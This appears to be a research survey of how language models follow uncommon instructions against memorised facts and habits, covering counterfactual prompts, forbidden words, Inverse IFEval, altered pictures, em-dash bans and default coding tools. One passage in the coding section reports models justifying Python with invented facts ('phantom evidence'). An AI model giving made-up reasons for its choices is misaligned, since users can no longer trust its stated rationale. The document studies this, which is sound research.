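Models accepted a false city more readily when it was obscure, such as Palikir, than when it was famous, such as Beijing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frequency simply made a word more likely. One possible reason is that models have also learned that Beijing is the capital of China, which conflicts with the prompt.

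Yu and colleagues also searched for the part of the model that favoured memory. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, they found a single attention head, one of the model's 384 units that move information between positions. Reversing its output raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86%. But on other kinds of facts, the same change made both the memorised answer and the prompt's answer less common. The head mostly promoted words related to geography, so it was not a general control over whether the model used memory or context.

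These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models, including the GPT-2 series, Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and both base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion) and Ministral-3 (3 to 14 billion). They used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. Because most of the training data are private, they used a general word list to estimate how often each country appears.

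Seventeen of the 31 models clearly gave memorised answers more often for common countries, as expected. Others did not show this pattern at all, as this selection shows.

| Model | Memorised answers, rarest tenth of countries | Memorised answers, most common tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Ministral-3 14B, base | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 25.3% | 24.0% |
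| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, post-trained | 11.4% | 9.3% |

The post-trained Qwen3 14B is weak evidence against a frequency effect because it almost never gave the memorised answer, so any effect would have been hard to detect. Its base version is a better counterexample because it gave the memorised answer for about a quarter of the countries at both ends of the scale.

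Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model trained on enough text may learn even rare facts so well that frequency stops mattering, or their word list may poorly reflect what Qwen3 was trained on. The amount of text cannot be the full explanation, because the 4B base model was reportedly trained on the same 36 trillion tokens and shows one of the largest frequency effects. Perhaps a model needs both a lot of text and enough parameters to store it.

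Across all 31 models, larger ones gave more memorised answers, but this was partly because some small models had not learned the facts. Post-training raised the share of memorised capitals by 41 percentage points in Ministral-3's Instruct versions but lowered it by 10 points in Qwen3. All the prompts were plain text without the chat format used in post-training, so the same models might behave differently as assistants.

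A more basic limit of these studies is that they measure how a memorized fact competes with a statement, rather than with an instruction. If a prompt claims that London is the capital of Poland, a model that replies "Warsaw" is correct and has not disobeyed an instruction. A clear request to use the statement would probably change the results.

### How much the wording matters

In some of these models, the phrasing of the question mattered more than frequency did. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question about the capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". The share of memorised answers from the post-trained Qwen3 14B rose from 0% to 95%, even though the false statement stayed the same. A user who tried only one phrasing would therefore misjudge how strongly the model favours memorised answers.

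Repeating the false statement also had a large effect. The 12B Pythia model chose the false city about half the time when the statement appeared once, but every Pythia model chose it in 85 to 97% of cases when the statement appeared twice. The source of a claim matters too. Kawada and Kellis found that all nine of their arithmetic models accepted an answer less often when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" than when the user reported a calculator's result.

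Negative wording can make models less likely to follow an instruction, but it doesn't always. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested eleven models on a requirement that means the same in positive or negative form, an exact number of words. "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length 49.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% for "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". But "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words", a double negative, did as well as the positive version.

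Zhan and colleagues then varied the positive instruction on nine of the models. Moving the number to the end of a longer sentence reduced compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst negative wording. Negation is therefore not the only cause, and may not be the main one. Stating the target early in a short instruction seems safer than merely avoiding the word "not". Counting words is hard for language models, so these failures need not involve a popular default.

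When models write code, an instruction's format may matter less than what it asks for. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) found no detectable difference in compliance when models received the same technical requirements as full sentences, short phrases or coded tags. Models complied with requirements that went against their usual approach about 9 percentage points less often than with conventional ones.

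### Whether to name the forbidden word

Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word, because naming it sometimes raises its probability. The evidence for this advice is thin. Rana did not test any alternative wording, and most prompts in which the instruction raised the word's probability still succeeded (about 240, against 170 that failed, based on the paper's percentages).

The card game Taboo is a more useful comparison. Players describe a word without using a list of related words, so a description of "beach" might have to avoid "sand" and "sea". In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), two open models played Taboo in Italian with 194 cards. When the prompt left out the forbidden words, 34.0% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions happened to obey the rules, compared with 91.2% when the prompt listed them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 72.2% with the list, and 97.4% when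 it could reason before answering.

Naming the words had a clear benefit here, even in a smaller model than the one Rana tested. A description can take many forms, whereas Rana's prompts pushed the model towards a single word. Most practical requests, such as avoiding a certain library, probably also leave more freedom than Rana's prompts did.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger backlash, in which models became more likely to produce a word just after an instruction not to mention it. The title refers to psychological experiments in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. However, the main comparison was with the word's probability after a long stretch of unrelated text, not with a prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it, so the rise could come simply from having just seen the word.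 The nine models were also mostly small or old, and gpt-oss-20b, one of the newest, showed little or no effect.

Fouilhé and colleagues ran a similar comparison to separate the effect of mentioning a city from the effect of negation. They changed the false statement to say that the capital is *not* London. The smallest Pythia model they tested still preferred the named city 97% of the time, about as often as without the "not". In the 12B version, negation cut the figure from 51% to 9%. Small models may respond mostly to the mention of the city, while larger ones may make better use of the "not".

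A prompt that describes a forbidden concept without naming it may still put that concept into the model's internal state. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers detected forbidden concepts even when the prompt only described them and the model avoided the word. In the later layers, the traces were often weaker than when the prompt asked for the concept. These results give little reason to think that describing a forbidden concept is safer than naming it, though the traces do not show that the model is about to break the rule.

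The better reason to avoid a bare prohibition is that it does not tell the model what to do instead. Suppose a model chooses library A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. If an instruction rules out A and the others keep their proportions, B's share rises to 83% and C's to only 17%, so a user who wants C has to ask for it. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) found a similar advantage to stating the alternative when models play a person with a given trait and the trait affects answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that said where the trait applied and what to do elsewhere limited this spillover more often than a prohibition alone, though it did not always work.

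A sensible instruction therefore names the wanted option first, then any particular default to avoid, as in "Use C for this. Do not use A." Leaving out A's name would make the rule less clear, and the priming effect this would guard against seems uncommon.

When a violation would be serious, enforcing the rule in software is safer than relying on wording. Whoever runs the model can set the probability of forbidden words to zero while it generates text. Candussio and colleagues did this with Gemma and raised compliance to 98.5%, though their filter sometimes blocked harmless words that shared a stem with a forbidden one. People who use a model through a company's service usually cannot do this, but they can have a program reject any output that contains the forbidden word or library.

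## Tests in which the instruction asks for something uncommon

The forbidden-word experiments used prompts with a single natural answer, so their results may not carry over to ordinary requests. Other researchers have tested a wider range of uncommon instructions, from code without comments to football matches in which a miss scores a point. Larger models and models that reason before answering usually do better on these tests, with some clear exceptions. However, many of the failures are not overrides, and few are clearly caused by how often something appears in the pretraining text.

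### Eight kinds of inverted instruction

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. The example answers that developers use in post-training tend to be correct, tidy and well formatted, and the benchmark's instructions go against those conventions. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and experts reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

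| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | A multiple-choice sum with four wrong options |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Three sentences with one, two and three typos |
| Code without comments | 198 | A database command with no comments |
| Unconventional formatting | 82 | Ten pieces of fitness advice with no list or paragraph breaks |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Ten easy questions, of which the model must get exactly five right |
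| Instructional induction | 154 | A simple question that resembles a familiar maths problem |
| Mid-turn modification | 108 | A request that the user withdraws later in the same prompt |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | A question to answer only from a passage containing a false statement |

Language models grade the answers against a written rubric for each question. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compared these grades with scores that human experts had verified. By choosing a separate grading model for each type and improving the grading prompts, they raised the graders' accuracy from 88% to 98%. The 98% figure may be slightly optimistic if they measured it on the same answers they used to choose the graders. Some graders, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test.

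OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 22 models tested in English, with 75.7 out of 100, followed by o3-mini with 74.7 and GPT-5 with 73.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 67.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 50.3. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came last with 30.4. All these models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models behave.

The models could probably do most of the tasks even then. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues let five models answer each question 32 times and counted only the best attempt, four of them scored close to or above 90. Lucky answers also raise scores under this method, but the results suggest that the models often failed at tasks they could sometimes do.

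### Where thinking helped and where it did not

A "thinking" model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-235B, a thinking version and one that answers directly.

| Type | English, direct | English, thinking | Chinese, direct | Chinese, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 35 | 6 | 45 | 17 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 36 | 57 | 26 | 71 |
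| Code without comments | 85 | 80 | 71 | 83 |
| Unconventional formatting | 22 | 58 | 39 | 69 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 22 | 58 | 20 | 95 |
| Instructional induction | 47 | 40 | 58 | 63 |
| Mid-turn modification | 59 | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Counterfactual answering | 52 | 69 | 50 | 67 |
| Overall | 40 | 54 | 43 | 71 |

These two versions may differ in more than thinking. But Zhang, Lei and colleagues also ran a single model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, with thinking on and off, and it scored higher with thinking in both languages. They suggest that thinking lets a model draft an answer, detect that the draft breaks the instruction and correct it. This is plausible, although they did not test it directly.

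Thinking made question correction much worse in both languages, and the smaller Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern. An answer from Claude Opus 4 suggests one reason. Asked for the weight of an empty cup, the model correctly worked out 75 grams, which was not among the options. It noticed the problem but chose 45 grams anyway, calling it "a reasonable middle value".

On code without comments, thinking lowered the reported score slightly in English and raised it in Chinese, but these scores may belong to unconventional formatting. A weighted average of the eight types matches the overall scores only if code without comments has 82 questions and unconventional formatting has 198, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues give the reverse. If they accidentally swapped the two columns of scores, thinking helped with code in both languages and had mixed results on formatting.

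The tables in *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contain at least one other oddity. DeepSeek-V3.1's score on deliberately incorrect answers changed from 0 in the first version of the paper to 28.7 in the later one, but its overall score stayed at 34.4. Small differences between models or instruction types therefore deserve little weight.

### What a low score means

Inverse IFEval targets habits from post-training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues did not measure how common each habit is in pretraining text or pair each unusual request with an otherwise identical ordinary one. They did compare the models' rankings with those on IFEval, an older test of conventional instructions. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct came fifth on IFEval but near the bottom on Inverse IFEval, so unusual instructions seem to pose a separate difficulty, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

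Some types of test contain no instruction for the model to override. In one question-correction item, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks how many they assemble together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A model that picks the nearest option has answered badly, but the user never told it to reject the options.

Models may fail to give wrong answers on request for reasons other than what was most frequent in their training text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 33 on these questions in English, compared with more than 70 on both code without comments and unconventional formatting. Developers train models to be truthful, which could have made the model less likely to state falsehoods. It could also have had difficulty keeping count of right and wrong answers.

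Some failures were clearly counting errors. When asked for three typos in a sentence, Claude Opus 4 wrote four: "colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty". A preference for correct spelling would have produced too few typos.

Other instructions were ambiguous. A user asked the same model to describe a travel plan without "a list or segmented form", and it replied in ordinary paragraphs. Zhang, Lei and colleagues counted this as a failure, but a reader could easily take "segmented" to mean headings or numbered steps.

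The code and formatting questions come closest to testing overrides, because most of them require something harmless that a model can easily do. In English, GPT-5 still failed 16% of one type and 27% of the other.

### Changing the rules of a familiar game

Changing one rule while keeping the rest of the task the same is a better way to isolate the effect of familiarity. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) does this with a football penalty shootout. Each side takes five shots, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. Normally a hit scores a point and the higher score wins. In one variant a miss scores the point, in another the lower score wins, and in others the teams earn ice cream or shoot a net into a ball. Each of 14 models judged 100 matches under each set of rules.

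| Models | Normal rules | Misses score | Lower score wins | Misses score, and teams shoot a net into a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheaper models | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Seven more expensive models | 93.7% | 84.6% | 91.0% | 83.1% |
| Two reasoning models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Because both sides take five shots, counting misses instead of goals reverses every result except a draw. When each shot has an even chance of going in, about 25% of matches end in a draw, so a model that ignored the new rule would be right only about 25% of the time. The averages are far above this, so the models mostly applied the new rule. The weakest, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81% to 48%.

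A rule that the lower score wins reverses the results just as thoroughly, but the cheaper models did no worse with it than with the normal rules. So contradicting real football is not enough to cause errors. Perhaps treating each miss as a success is harder than reversing the result once at the end. Albright and colleagues also found that the models they could check were less certain when they were wrong, and they accept that some errors may be due to chance rather than a pull towards the real rules.

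Reasoning initially removed all the errors in this test. But when the prompt included three solved matches as examples, the two reasoning models averaged 99% under the normal rules and 91% when misses scored. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this style of prompt. Another possible cause is that these questions came from the half that models had found hardest.

The experiment does not clearly show how model size affects performance. Albright and colleagues grouped the models by price, and the more expensive group did worse. But price is a poor measure of size, and that group included several older models.

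### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested the effect of model size more directly. They gave five Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification tasks and arithmetic problems. Each model received every item twice, once with a normal instruction and once with a contrary one that asked for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the right number.

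Their failure rate counts only items that the model got right under the normal instruction:

failure rate = P(original answer under the contrary instruction | correct under the normal one)

This stops a model from appearing to follow the instruction just because it could not give the original answer. The table gives the rates for three of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

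| Parameters | School reading questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

Larger models generally failed much less often, though not with every increase in size. On MultiArith, the 27-billion-parameter model returned the original number more often than the 9-billion-parameter one, despite being much better at the arithmetic. Wording also strongly affected medium-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings.

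The arithmetic column is less reliable than the others. Any number other than the original answer counts as success, even if it is not twice that answer, so the real failure rates may be higher. The smallest model also solved only about 9% of the MultiArith problems under the normal instruction, so its 60.7% is based on about 16 problems.

Farajidizaji and Raina switched thinking off, so they did not test whether reasoning would help. For multiple choice and sentiment, they looked only at the model's first token. A small model therefore had to find the right answer and avoid it in a single step, which it may have been unable to do. Its success under the normal instruction is evidence that it could find the right answer, but not that it could follow the opposite instruction.

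### Giving a word a new meaning

Later text in the prompt can also make an unusual instruction lose its effect. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, they might tell it to read "letter" as "mouse" and then ask it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray", where "mouse" is the usual word and "letter" the substitute. On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

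They then placed one sentence between the redefinition and the question. A sentence that used "letter" where "mouse" would normally appear, in line with the redefinition, had almost no effect. An ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs made "mouse" the preferred answer again. Similar sentences had little effect without a redefinition, so the reversal came from combining the sentence with the redefinition.

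This is a striking result for a single sentence, but it may not be an override. The instruction was about how to interpret a word, while the test measured which word the model would write. A model could read "letter" as "mouse" and still reasonably call the animal a mouse. The later sentence also gave the model some reason to think the old word was still in use. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only one model and did not let it reason first, so it is unclear whether model size or reasoning would reduce the effect.

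### Altered pictures

Models can also answer from memory when asked about a picture they have been given. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of well-known things and asked models to count features such as legs or stripes. The pictures included five-legged dogs, three-legged birds and an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. For animals, accuracy was 2%.

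Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that processes images, and it recovered the number of legs with 95% accuracy, so failures in image processing do not fully explain the models' errors. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered the models' accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%, which suggests that recognising the subject triggered the memorised number.

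The models also did poorly on pictures they could not have memorised. On grids of shapes invented for the test, they correctly counted the contents of the one odd cell only 22% of the time, and many of their wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Models' answers can evidently be biased towards what is typical in the picture itself, as well as what was typical in training.

A question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" does not ask the model to do anything unusual, so a wrong answer is closer to a mistake than to disobedience. Vo and colleagues also told models to rely only on the details in the image, but this explicit instruction against answering from memory improved accuracy only slightly. These failures look more like an override, though the models may not have been able to count correctly.

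On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then declined with still more reasoning, although the share of familiar answers kept falling. Access to cropping and zooming tools raised o4-mini's accuracy by only about 2 points, partly because it used them on just 30% of questions. In the two open model families that Vo and colleagues compared, larger models gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones.

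Newer results are similar for counting but more varied elsewhere. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 93.2% of the original counting pictures but only 15.1% of the edited ones, where it gave the familiar answer 84.5% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL counted no better than the 8-billion version, but accuracy on questions about whether something was present rose from 32% to 74%. On industrial images, GPT-5 was right on 85% of the edited pictures, compared with 73% of the originals. These models are all from 2025, and current ones may do better.

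### Riddles with plain answers

Something similar happens in text when a plain question resembles a well-known puzzle. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared genuine riddles with questions that sound like riddles but have a literal answer. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the imitations, even though they shifted somewhat towards literal reasoning on the imitations.

Memorisation probably explains part of the gap between scores on genuine riddles and on imitations. Given the first 40% of a genuine riddle, some models reproduced the rest almost word for word in up to 43% of cases, and models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them. The high score on genuine riddles may overstate how well the models reason. It is less clear how many of the errors on the imitations came from recalling a particular answer and how many from a general tendency to give riddles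 clever answers.

The instructional-induction questions in Inverse IFEval are similarly misleading. One prompt stated that a car weighed 1,500 kilograms, added details about its speed and air resistance, and then asked for its weight. Claude Opus 4 calculated about 91 kilograms instead of giving the stated figure.

By late 2026, ordinary riddles were mostly easy for language models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on puzzles written by people, describes plain riddles as "the solved genre". Only 3 of the 75 riddles in its main comparison were too hard for every model. But a model that does well on such riddles can still be fooled by imitations of them, so this result is not evidence that the problem has gone away.

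### The em dash

The most familiar complaint about models' stubborn habits concerns the em dash, the long dash that writers use to set off a phrase. Most keyboards have no key for it, as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out, so a person often has to make a deliberate effort to type one, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. Many readers now treat it as a sign of machine-written text. Users who didn't want their writing to look generated asked models to stop using it, but the dashes often kept appearing.

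In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how well such requests work. Models wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics under three conditions: with no restriction, with a ban on headings, lists and other formatting, and with the same ban plus the sentence "Do not use em dashes." The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
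|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Formatting ban | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Formatting and em dash ban | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

The last row measures disobedience, since GPT-4.1 still used about four em dashes per essay after the user had forbidden them. In a smaller test with 5,000-word essays, its rate under the em dash ban was higher, at 6.97 per 1,000 words. The middle row does not measure disobedience, because an em dash is ordinary punctuation and the formatting ban did not mention it.

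GPT-4.1's failure passes all four checks for an override. The ban was in a short prompt with no earlier conversation, so it almost certainly reached the model. It was unambiguous, and anyone can check compliance by searching for the character. The model was able to write without em dashes, since it cut its rate by two-thirds and a comma or full stop can nearly always replace one. Freeburg used no system prompt, and there is no reason to think any of OpenAI's higher-ranking rules required the dashes.

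The frequency of em dashes in human writing is a much less likely source of the habit. In eight published essays by people, Freeburg found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's unrestricted rate was more than three times that average. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used only four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the post-trained version used none. Post-training can therefore remove the habit, and it may have strengthened the habit in other models. OpenAI has not released GPT-4.1's base model, so outsiders cannot check this directly.

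Freeburg theorizes that models learn to use dashes as dividers from text in Markdown, a formatting language common on programming sites, and that post-training then strengthens or suppresses the tendency. Freeburg concedes that this theory is hard to disprove because it fits both high and low rates of dash use. The engineer Sean Goedecke has proposed instead that the dashes come from nineteenth-century books in the training data. Either source could have contributed, but neither explains why models trained on similar text differ so much.

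Newer models seem to have largely overcome the problem. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now obeyed users who banned em dashes in their custom instructions, which are preferences saved in the settings. Freeburg's tests in early 2026 did not use that feature, but both newer models in the table followed the ban completely. Claude Opus 4.6 provides better evidence that a model can follow an instruction against a strong habit, because it used more than eight em dashes per 1,000 words without a ban. GPT-5.4 rarely used them even without a ban, so OpenAI may have mostly removed the habit itself.

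## Which software tools models pick when the user names none

People who ask a model for code often let it choose the tools. Its choices then don't override any instruction about tools, but they show the defaults that such an instruction would have to overcome. They could also affect which tools people adopt.

Models released up to 2024 relied heavily on Python and a few long-established libraries. Coding agents in 2026 still give nearly unanimous answers to some questions, but they often pass over a well-known tool in favour of a newer one or write the code themselves. This makes it hard to attribute all of their defaults to popularity.

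### A preference for established libraries

Twist and colleagues tested eight models released between late 2022 and late 2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 525 tasks from BigCodeBench, a public set of Python problems with reference solutions, and removed any task whose description named a library used in its solution. The prompt told the model to use an external library (one that does not come with Python) but did not say which. Each model answered each task three times.

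Every model used NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) more than any other library. Models imported NumPy for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The paper's headline figure is that NumPy use differed from the reference solution in up to 45% of cases, or 48% in earlier drafts. The paper describes the 45% both as a share of all tasks and as a share of the tasks where a model imported NumPy. The second is probably right, since 192 is only 37% of all 525 tasks.

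A reference solution is only one way to solve a problem, so an extra import is not necessarily a mistake. The instruction to use an external library could also have encouraged needless imports, but Twist and colleagues found similar preferences with stricter and looser versions of the prompt. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, although thousands are in wide use. Twist and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity, which is less convincing because the reference solutions used only 34.

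Twist and colleagues then looked for alternatives that were gaining stars on GitHub faster than the tools the models picked most often. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code, and users star a project to bookmark it publicly.

| Job | Models' favourite | Use | Alternative | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | pandas (2010) | 58% of tasks | Polars (2020) | Never |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013) | One task |
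| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% of replies | FastAPI (2018) | 9% of replies |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% of replies | Ray (2016) | 16% of replies |

Twist and colleagues acknowledge that stars are a weak measure of merit. A library can attract attention without being better for a particular job, and a fast-growing library may still have far fewer users. Age does not fully explain the pattern. Celery, another library for distributed computing, dates from 2009, but models used it in only 0.4% of replies.

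FastAPI's use also varied widely between models, around an average of 9%. It appeared in 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, 23% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's and 2% of GPT-4o mini's, and the other five models never used it. The two Claude models had the most recent training data of the eight, running to July 2024, so the preference for Flask may already have been fading. Mistral 7B is a partial counterexample, since its data ran to about May 2024 and it used Flask every time, but it is also a much smaller model.

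### Python for jobs that suit other languages

When Twist and colleagues gave the models general programming problems without naming a language, 90 to 97% of the solutions were in Python. The problems were mostly short exercises, for which Python is a reasonable choice. The researchers also ran a harder test with five projects they considered better suited to other languages: a web server that handles many requests at once, a graphical interface for several operating systems, a low-latency trading platform, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a system-level application. Each model wrote initial code for each project 100 times.

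Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript led in eight. The paper's statement that Python dominates in 58% of cases refers to these combinations, not to individual replies. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

Some of these results look more sensible on closer inspection. Five of the eight models mostly wrote the web server in JavaScript, a common choice for handling many connections, and Llama 3.2 always wrote it in Go. The trading platform is a clearer case of a poor default, because seven models mostly used Python for a system that has to react as fast as possible. But the prompt asked only for "initial code", and a human programmer might well sketch the system in Python before rewriting the slow parts.

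Python's share of public code probably cannot explain a default this strong. Twist and colleagues note that Python first had the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, so a model trained on an even sample of GitHub should use a wider mix of languages. They suspect that model developers add extra Python to the training data or encourage its use in post-training. Sharpening could also contribute, since it can turn a modest lead into a nearly unanimous choice.

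The default also depends on the wording of the task. On AixBench, a problem set whose reference solutions are in Java, both Claude models used Java more often than Python, although the prompts named neither language. The task descriptions presumably resembled the text that usually accompanies Java code, and a model learns what is common in similar passages.

### Recommending one language and writing another

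Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages for the same five projects. They collected three rankings for each project and averaged them. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and project (83%), the language the model used most was not its top recommendation.

For languages, the full rankings showed no statistically significant correlation on Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when their orders are opposite. This adds little to the first result, because many models wrote all 100 replies in a single language. That language tops the usage ranking and the rest are tied, so there is hardly any order to compare.

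Every prompt started a new session, so the model could not see its recommendation when it wrote the code, and the 83% figure does not show a model ignoring advice it had just given. The two prompts may also draw on different parts of the training text. An article comparing languages for low-latency trading is likely to praise C++, while a reply that starts writing code for a stranger is more likely to use Python. A model that had learned both patterns accurately would recommend C++ when asked to compare languages and write Python when asked for code.

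Twist, Stone and colleagues published the LangChoiceBench benchmark in August 2026. According to Daniel Vaughan's *LangChoiceBench and the Python Over-Selection Problem* (2026), it covers 25 models and 28 projects in seven areas of software where Python is often a poor default. All 25 models chose Python too often. Smaller open-weight models preferred Python more strongly than larger commercial ones and used fewer languages overall.

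The benchmark also includes 9,826 samples of the models' written reasoning. Models often recommended one language and wrote another, and in some cases the code contradicted a choice the model had made in its reasoning. These cases are stronger evidence of inconsistency than the earlier study provides, because the choice was already in the model's context when it wrote the code.

Models also justified Python with invented facts about the context, which Twist, Stone and colleagues call "phantom evidence". A model's stated reason for a choice therefore doesn't reliably show whether the choice suits the project.

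Daniel Vaughan reports no percentages for Python, so his account does not show whether the preference for it has weakened since 2024. He advises users to name the language they want in an instruction file, which helps only if agents follow such files.

### What agents use in existing projects

A starter project with no existing code gives a model unusual freedom, since most professional programming takes place in codebases where people have already chosen the main tools. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined agents' work in existing codebases. They analysed 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. Five agents (Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Copilot and Codex) wrote these pull requests for 1,832 GitHub projects in TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go and C#.

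In 29.5% of the pull requests, the agent's changes imported at least one library, including those built into the language. In 21.8% (5,823), they imported an external library. But only 345 pull requests (1.3%) added a new dependency, meaning another package for the project to install. So at most 6% of the pull requests that imported an external library also added a dependency. In the rest, the agent presumably used a library the project already had.

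The true rate may be somewhat higher. Only 9 of 7,480 pull requests in TypeScript or JavaScript added a dependency, which seems very low for languages whose users rely on many small packages. Twist and Zhang searched fragments of changed files for text patterns, a method they accept can miss cases. They also suggest that agents may avoid new dependencies because they often have trouble installing packages and resolving conflicts between them.

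Agents imported 3,988 different external packages. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow preferences found in the earlier study and suggest that working in a real project encourages broader choices. The comparison is loose because much of the variety must come from the projects themselves. For example, an agent that adds a page to a website built with React, a popular interface library, will import React because the site already uses it.

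New dependencies are a better guide to what agents choose, and these were varied too. The 345 pull requests contained 2,128 additions, covering 1,119 different packages. The most common Python addition, the requests library, appeared in only 24 of the 200 Python pull requests that added a dependency. But much of this variety comes from a few pull requests that set up new projects, and users may have named some of the packages.

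An agent can add many different packages across tasks and still have a fixed default for each task. For example, it might always add Stripe when a project needs payments and pytest when it needs tests, and be just as predictable for a thousand other needs. Detecting such defaults requires making the same request many times.

### What Claude Code and Codex choose for new projects

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested which tools three Claude models pick when the user names none. The earlier figures for Zustand and Redux match this survey's. Ong and Vikati's company, Amplifying, sells such tests, so it has a commercial interest in presenting agents' choices as important, but its surveys give sample sizes and describe their methods in some detail.

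Ong and Vikati ran Claude Code on four small starter projects, with requests such as "add user authentication" that never named a tool. They covered 20 categories of tool, phrased each request in five ways, ran everything three times and reset the project after each prompt. Claude Code then classified the 2,430 replies and identified a main choice in 2,073 of them. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that using the same product to make and classify the choices could introduce bias.

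In some categories, Claude Code almost always chose the same tool. It chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 replies about automated testing and release, and Stripe in 64 of 70 about payments. In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the prompts with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which chose GitHub Actions all 55 times and Stripe all 21 times.

Other choices depended on the project. In the first survey, all three models always chose Vercel to host the two TypeScript web projects, but they usually chose its rival Railway for the Python project. Fable 5's most common choice varied by project in 13 of the 20 categories. Some of the near-unanimous answers may reflect the project more than a general preference. For example, one sample reply recommended GitHub Actions because the code was already on GitHub.

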